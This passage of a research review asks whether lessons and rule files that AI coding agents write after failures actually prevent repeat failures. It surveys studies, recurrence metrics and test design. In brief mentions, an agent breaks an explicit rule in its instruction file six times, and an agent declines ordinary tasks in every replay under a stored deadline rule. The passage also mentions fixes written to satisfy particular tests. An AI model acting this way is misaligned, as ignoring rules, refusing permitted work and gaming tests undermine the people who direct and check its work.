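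### Rules that agents write for themselves

Most of these results come from rules that people wrote. *ContextCov* used rule files written by a model, but the model based them on existing project documentation, not on failures. An agent could find its own lesson easier to follow because the lesson resembles text the model would produce anyway. The lesson could also be vaguer, or it could be precise but wrong, and then following it would do harm.

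In the clearest direct comparison, machine-written rules outperformed human-written ones. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes RuleEvolve, a system that generates coding rules, tests them and removes those that don't improve performance. On the BCB benchmark, GPT-5 mini solved 46% of tasks with the evolved rules and 31% with human-written ones, while using nearly 40% fewer tokens. On HumanEval, where success was already about 99%, programs written with the evolved rules averaged 12.7 lines, compared with 21.7.

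The advantage may come from the testing rather than from who wrote the rules. An incident lesson usually enters a rule file after one failure, without that testing. The comparison also measures how many tasks the agent solved, not whether it followed either set of rules.

Untested files that models write for a whole project have done worse. Voria and colleagues summarise an experiment by Gloaguen and others in which model-written files slightly lowered agents' success at fixing issues and developer-written ones slightly raised it. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) describes the same results as showing no consistent improvement from generated files and only marginal gains from human-written ones.

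Human-written rules may also be a weak standard of comparison. According to Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, a 2026 study by Zhang and others found that randomly sampled rules performed about as well as rules people selected. Among individual rules, only explicit prohibitions improved performance. If random rules help as much as chosen ones, better performance after adding a lesson doesn't show that the lesson's content caused the improvement.

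*Decision Context* comes closest to testing incident lessons because one version of its system learned from the agent's own failed tool calls. A separate model read only the record of those calls and wrote directives about recurring mistakes. On ten scenarios designed to test this kind of learning, compliance rose from 0% to 78%. The agent followed these directives reliably but often ignored the human corrections that the same system retrieved. However, the directives appeared under a heading that called them mandatory, while the corrections were raw conversation, so the difference could be due to the text's form, placement or author.

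Dhuri planned to compare a human-written rule file with one written by an agent, but did not run that part of the study. In a fair test, the failed agent and an engineer would each write a rule for every failure in the same set. One group of sessions would get the agent's rules, another would get the engineer's, and a third would get an unrelated rule of the same length. The investigator would then create new situations where the rules apply, and count both how often the agent follows each rule and how often it makes the mistake.

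## Whether the failure comes back

Because an agent can follow a stored rule and still repeat the failure, an investigator has to measure recurrence separately from compliance.

### When nothing has happened

An agent may go months without another mistaken deletion because nobody has asked it to clear out a folder. It may also have cleared folders correctly by luck, or the developer may have switched to a newer model that looks inside folders without being told.

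An agent can succeed after a failure by luck, because agents often both succeed and fail at the same task. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) ran an agent eight times on the 89 shell-command tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The agent used the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B and had no lessons from earlier runs. It solved 23 tasks every time, 23 never, and 43 only some of the time. On those 43 tasks, a failure followed by a success is quite likely even if the agent has learned nothing.

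Agents write lessons after failures, so the tasks that have a lesson include many on which the agent was just unlucky. The agent would tend to do better on those next time regardless of what it wrote.

If a failure has probability $p$ each time its trigger appears, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ appearances is $(1-p)^n$. A failure with a 30% chance each time has about a 17% chance of not occurring in five appearances.

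A repeated failure is also hard to interpret. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that ran machine-learning experiments. Its instruction file included a warning that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) caused overfitting, and a rule not to test this again. The agent tested it at least six times across several runs, on the grounds that the context was different. The rule didn't prevent these repeats, but it might have reduced their number, which only a comparison with runs without the rule could show.

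### A fair test

The quantity to measure is the failure rate among runs in which the failure could have happened:

$$R = \frac{\text{runs in which the failure occurred}}{\text{runs in which its trigger occurred}}$$

The effect of a lesson is the difference between $R$ without it and $R$ with it.

An investigator can get enough triggers by repeating the disk-space request in fresh copies of the project with the outdated README. Some copies could keep the original folder names, to test whether the agent avoids that exact accident. Others could have different folders and a different misleading document, to test whether the lesson applies more widely. Every run should use the same model version.

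The investigator then divides the runs into groups that differ only in what the agent knows about the failure:

| What the agent receives | What this group is for |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Measures how often the failure happens anyway |
| A notice that an earlier attempt failed | Shows whether a bare warning is enough |
| The transcript of the failed attempt | Shows whether the raw record is enough |
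| The lesson | Shows whether summarising the failure adds anything |
| A lesson about an unrelated failure | Shows whether the lesson's content matters |

The first group, runs without the memory, is easy to leave out because memory can seem to cause failures even without that comparison. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) describes robots that kept recipes from earlier tasks. The robots failed in 93 of 510 test episodes, and in 41 of those failures they reused coordinates from memory. But in the nut-tightening task, the robot relied on stored coordinates for more than half of its movements in all 6 failures and all 14 successes. Telling whether the recipe helped or hurt would require runs without it.

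The failed attempt should also be the agent's own. In the study of outdated experience described earlier, Xu and colleagues calculated that a test using hand-written histories with a checking step would have detected only about a fifth of the harm that agents' own experience caused them.

Each group also needs some unrelated tasks. A rule could prevent every mistaken deletion by making the agent refuse all clean-up work, and that rule would get a perfect score on a test that counted only deletions.

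Finally, a few runs are not enough to show that a failure is gone. If it doesn't occur in three runs, its true rate could still be as high as 63%, since a failure that common would be absent from all three about 5% of the time. Twenty runs without the failure lower that limit to about 14%.

### Repairs that needed no lesson

Kansal and colleagues used several of these comparisons. They took 185 tasks that their agent had failed, from Terminal-Bench and two other benchmarks, and gave it each task on three more occasions. One version of the agent had a stored lesson and the other tried again without one. Both had up to two attempts per occasion.

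The Self-Direction system stores a lesson as an adapter, a small set of extra model weights, rather than as text. The model reflects on its failed run and writes up to 24 short examples of better behaviour, which the system uses to train the adapter. The system can load and unload the adapter, and the original weights stay frozen. The process takes about eight minutes per failure on one high-end GPU and requires a model whose weights the developer can access.

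The paper reports percentages, from which the counts follow:

| Outcome for the 185 past mistakes | Plain retry | With adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Solved on the first occasion | 42 (22.7%) | 52 (28.1%) |
| Solved on the first two | 22 (11.9%) | 40 (21.6%) |
| Solved on all three | 18 (9.7%) | 35 (18.9%) |
| First successes that lasted through all three | 42.9% | 67.3% |

With plain retries and no lesson, 18 old mistakes still disappeared for three occasions in a row, about half as many as with the adapters. If the agent had been given a useless rule, the rule would have seemed to fix them. If every mistake had had the same 22.7% chance of being solved, only about two would have been solved three times in a row. Many of the 18 were therefore probably tasks that the agent could usually do and had once failed by bad luck.

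The adapters solved 17 more mistakes on all three occasions, a gain of 9.2 percentage points. A rough calculation that treats the two columns as independent samples puts the gain between about 2 and 16 points. Most of it came from GAIA, a set of research questions, where the count rose from 7 to 20, while on Terminal-Bench it rose from 6 to 7. The last row of the table is harder to interpret, because the 42 and 52 first successes were not the same set of tasks.

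The adapter's content mattered. When Kansal and colleagues loaded the least relevant adapter on GAIA, the agent recovered from 9.6% of its failures, which was worse than a plain retry. With the full method, it recovered from 27.7% of them, but 7 of those 28 recoveries came from a final attempt made without any adapter.

Written lessons did less well than the adapters. A shared file of the agent's reflections, much like a rule file, recovered 18.1% of the failures it was tried on. Two extra attempts with no lesson recovered 17.8% (18 of 101). The adapters' success is therefore not evidence that a line in CLAUDE.md would work.

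Self-Direction also wouldn't prevent an incident in normal use. It tries each task with the unmodified model first and loads an adapter only if that attempt fails, by which time the agent could already have deleted a folder. This also makes the check on unrelated tasks easy to pass, because no adapter is loaded for tasks the unmodified model can solve. An irrelevant adapter could do harm on retries, but success rates held steady there unless the system accepted adapters from very dissimilar tasks.

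A smaller experiment comes closer to testing whether a lesson from one failure helps on tasks the agent has not seen, as an incident lesson must. Kansal and colleagues trained 28 adapters on failures from easy GAIA tasks and tried them on 86 harder, unseen tasks. The adapters turned nine failures into successes, compared with two for a plain second attempt.

### The lesson against the transcript

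Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested written lessons directly in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* They used 75 real bugs from Python projects, each with tests that fail until someone fixes the bug. GPT-5.4 mini made six separate attempts to fix each bug, and 181 attempts failed.

Each failed attempt then got five retries, all starting from the original code. One retry used the original prompt unchanged. The other four added a shortened transcript of the failure, a lesson the model had written from that transcript, an automatic digest of the test errors, or both the lesson and the digest. Ye and colleagues repeated the first three conditions with the larger GPT-5.4, which had failed 85 times. The table shows how many retries fixed the bug and the gain over the unchanged prompt in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

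| Added to the prompt | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.8% fixed | 43.5% fixed |
| Transcript | +9.4 (−0.5 to +18.9) | +10.6 (−8.9 to +29.3) |
| Lesson | +7.2 (−2.3 to +17.4) | +7.1 (−9.2 to +22.7) |
| Test digest | +5.5 (−1.2 to +12.8) | Not tested |
| Lesson and digest | +9.9 (+1.5 to +19.1) | Not tested |

Performance was better with every form of memory, but none of the gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The results are compatible with anything from almost no benefit to a substantial one.

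There was no evidence that the lesson beat the transcript it came from. Lessons did 1.7 points worse than transcripts with the smaller model (interval for the difference −8.7 to +4.9) and 3.5 points worse with the larger one, GPT-5.4 (−14.1 to +8.2). These intervals are too wide to show that the two are equally good. Writing a lesson takes an extra model call, but the lesson is much shorter than the transcript, which matters if an agent has to keep it for months.

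Ye and colleagues also tested the bare notice that an earlier attempt had failed and that the files were back in their original state. It had no clear effect on the success rate, which changed by +3.2 points for the smaller model (−5.0 to +11.9) and −7.1 points for the larger (−19.7 to +5.2). With the smaller model, the success rate was 12.2 points higher with the transcript than with the notice (+4.2 to +20.0). This was the only significant result among the study's twelve planned comparisons involving the notice, and it came from a run that stopped after 156 of the 181 failures. The lesson's advantage over the notice was about 6 points for both models and could be zero.

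The transcript seems to have helped mainly by getting the agent to make an edit. With the unchanged prompt, 30.9% of the smaller model's retries ended without an edit to any Python file, compared with 13.8% when it had the transcript. Retries that did make an edit nearly always edited the right file, with or without memory. Retries succeeded only slightly more often when the lesson listed a correct file first (37.6%) than otherwise (34.8%). Ye and colleagues did not assess whether the lessons' diagnoses were correct.

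Ye and colleagues also checked for side effects by running each project's full test suite on the smaller model's successful fixes. Of the 71 fixes made with the transcript, 11 failed other tests that the official fix passes, compared with 3 of the 67 made with a lesson and 3 of the 54 made with neither. When such fixes count as failures, the lesson's gain stays at 7.2 points and the transcript's falls to 5.0. The transcript may lead to more of these failures because an agent that sees the old test output writes code to satisfy those particular tests. However, they planned this check only after seeing the main results, and the numbers are small, so the lesson's lead over the transcript may be chance.

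The study also shows that a test of lessons can easily mislead. After the first 46 bugs, the transcript's gain was 18.6 points and highly significant. On the remaining 29 bugs, the transcript did 5.9 points worse than the unchanged prompt.

Most of the variation came from differences between failures. Of the 181 failures, no retry succeeded for 63 and all five succeeded for 17. Ye and colleagues had 52 bugs on which the agent failed at least once, and they estimate that reliably detecting a seven-point gain would take between 106 and 210. Adding bugs would help more than adding runs on the same bugs. A developer with one incident can still test whether a lesson prevents that failure, but not whether lessons work in general.

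The experiment tested lessons under fairly easy conditions, since the agent applied each one straight away to the bug it came from. A rule about folders may have to work months later in another project. On the other hand, each attempt allowed only eight responses from the model, and agents allowed more might make better use of what they remember.

### Six weeks in one repository

When lessons are in daily use, the project and the models keep changing. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tracked failures under these conditions in his own project, a collection of documents and scripts for job applications, language study and household administration. Three agent tools edited it every day. For six weeks in September and October 2026, he logged every failure that could plausibly happen again, along with its fix. The log contains 118 failures, including three from outside that period.

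A failure counted as recurring if another of the same kind happened after the fix. It counted as not recurring only if at least seven days had passed without one.

| Kind of failure | Total | Recurred | Did not | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated documentation | 48 | 13 | 0 | 35 |
| Wrong fact stated by an agent | 20 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Fault in the agent software or its provider | 14 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
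| Conflicts between copies of the files | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Destructive or risky action | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Broken rule | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk to secrets or privacy | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Other | 16 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| All | 118 | 39 | 8 | 71 |

Of the 47 failures with a known outcome, 39 (83%) recurred. That rate is almost certainly too high for all 118 failures, because a repeat could be recorded the next day, but a failure was recorded as not recurring only after a week without one. Depending on the outcomes of the other 71, the true rate could be anywhere from 33% to 93%. For 53 of those 71, the study ended less than a week after the fix. Many of them came from the day before the study ended, when two documentation audits found 35 failures.

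The 39 repeats also shouldn't be counted as 39 failed lessons, because Hassanzadeh Aliabadi fixed 57 of the 118 failures by correcting the document concerned, without adding any rule or check. He added or edited a written rule for 23 and fixed 38 with code. The record doesn't show how often each trigger returned, so even the eight cases with no recorded repeat may have had no chance to recur.

He then got better evidence by replaying five of the failures. For each one, he restored the project to its state just before the fix and made a second copy with only the fix added. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted the original task three times in each copy.

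| Past failure | Fix | Failed without the fix | Failed with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left old totals in the documents after adding a new instruction file | Check before saving to git | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoted a decision that a newer entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Used a forbidden dash in a cover letter | Check before saving to git | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiped unsaved notes with a git command | Guard on commands | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
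| Greatly overestimated how long a task would take | Written rule | Declined the task | Declined the task |

The outdated totals were the only failure that came back without its fix. They came back in all three runs without the check and in neither of the two runs with it that counted. The agent declined the task in a third run with the check. In the two that counted, git rejected the agent's first attempt to save and listed the wrong lines, and the agent corrected them. Even this difference would arise by chance about 10% of the time if the check did nothing.

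Judged only by the runs with the fixes, three more fixes would have looked successful. In the runs without the fixes, the agent avoided those mistakes anyway. The fixes may still be needed, because even a fairly common failure can be absent from three runs. The agent never tried the destructive git command, so the guard had nothing to block. The written ban on dashes was in both copies, so that replay tested only the automatic check. The reversed decision was the only case in which the agent faced the trigger with a written rule removed.

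The fifth replay went wrong because the agent read the current date from the computer's clock. It concluded that deadlines in the old project files were close and followed a different stored rule, which told it to put off inessential work near a deadline, so it declined the task in all six runs. Investigators who replay an incident should therefore set the clock back too.

Newer models may no longer make some of these mistakes. In a further test, two older versions of Sonnet used the forbidden dash in 2 of 12 cover letters, while Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash never used it in 12. The older Sonnet 4.5 overestimated its working time in 2 of 3 runs with the written rule and 2 of 3 without it. These samples are tiny, the original failures involved other models and tools, and a reconstructed task may lack whatever triggered the original mistake.

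All of this comes from one repository, whose owner designed the system, wrote most of the fixes and chose the replays. Still, he sensibly suggests recording which model made each rule necessary, then replaying the trigger without the rule after a model upgrade. This would give developers a reason to delete rules from files that otherwise keep growing. His 30 main replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so running each condition 20 times instead of three would have cost about $24.

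### The Error Recurrence Rate

A benchmark can present the conditions that trigger a failure every time. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested models that control a simulated household robot. In each of the 2,554 episodes, the model gets a record of earlier events, then a task in which it could use that record to avoid a particular mistake. In one episode, the record shows a failed attempt to open a locked top drawer, and the robot later has to choose a drawer to use.

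The benchmark's Error Recurrence Rate for a group of $N$ episodes is

$$\mathrm{ERR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\left(1, \frac{E_i}{\max(1, K_i)}\right)$$

where $E_i$ is the number of times the robot repeats the avoidable error in episode $i$, and $K_i$ is the number of decisions in the episode that depend on memory. Every episode has one such decision, so $K_i = 1$ and the rate is simply the share of episodes with at least one repeat. A robot that tries the locked drawer twice has $E_i = 2$ but still adds only 1 to the sum.

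What counts as a repeat depends on the kind of task. The robot might try a container it should know is unusable, go to where an object was before someone moved it, or look for an object in a kind of place that doesn't match the record. It might also put something away in a place that contradicts earlier corrections. A program finds these errors in the robot's actions, so the score doesn't depend on the model's own account.

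Recurrence is measured separately from success. A robot that first looks for a book in its old location and then finds it in the new one completes the task but still counts as repeating the error. A robot can also fail without repeating the error. In the tasks with unusable containers, InternVL3-8B repeated the known error in only 10.3% of episodes, compared with 14.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, but it completed only 5.3% of the tasks, compared with Gemini's 60.5%. InternVL3-8B probably often failed before it reached the point where it could repeat the error. A low recurrence rate is therefore a good sign only if the agent also completes the tasks.

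Better memory can reduce how often a model repeats errors. Averaged over the four kinds of task, GPT-5.4 mini repeated errors in 38.8% of episodes when it had the whole record as text, and in 24.3% when it used a memory system built by Liang and colleagues. However, the researchers constructed the records, so the model was not learning from its own failures, and it did not write an incident report.

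In *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), agents did have to recover from their own failures. They played puzzle games through an ordinary screen interface, and in some games a legal move could make a level unsolvable without any warning. When the researchers told agents that a board was lost, the agents restarted, but most made the level unsolvable again, whether or not they had a memory of the failed attempt. The researchers conclude that agents judge a move by its visible progress and not by the options it leaves open. If so, a note about one lost board would not correct this habit.

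### When later failures look similar

*DeepEdu-F* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure that seems to show lessons failing on a large scale. Its agent worked through 500 financial calculation problems, adding lessons to a stored playbook as it went, and failed 142 of them. For each failure, a model described the error and diagnosed its cause. The researchers converted these texts into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and counted two failures as related if their similarity was above 0.8. By this measure, 115 of the 142 failures (81.0%) resembled at least one later failure, and 73 resembled at least five.

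Nguyen and colleagues did not make the same count for an agent without a playbook. Such an agent might have failed 142 times too, or 250 times. The count can't include failures that a lesson prevented, so it can't show on its own how well the lessons worked.

Two similar descriptions may also refer to different mistakes. Because the problems all came from one narrow field, descriptions of unrelated errors in financial formulas could share much of their vocabulary. Measuring how often descriptions of failures with known, different causes exceed the 0.8 threshold would show how serious this is.

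The measure hardly depends on when the failures happened. If five failures all resemble one another, four of them have a later match, whatever the order. The result is 80% whether all five happened within the first ten problems and the lesson then ended them, or they were spread evenly over all 500. The 81.0% therefore shows that the agent's failures fell into groups of similar failures, but not that they continued after the agent had written a lesson about them.

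To test whether the playbook reduces repeat failures, the researchers could run the same 500 problems in the same order with and without it, several times each. They could then compare how often each kind of failure occurs after the point where the agent first wrote a lesson about it.
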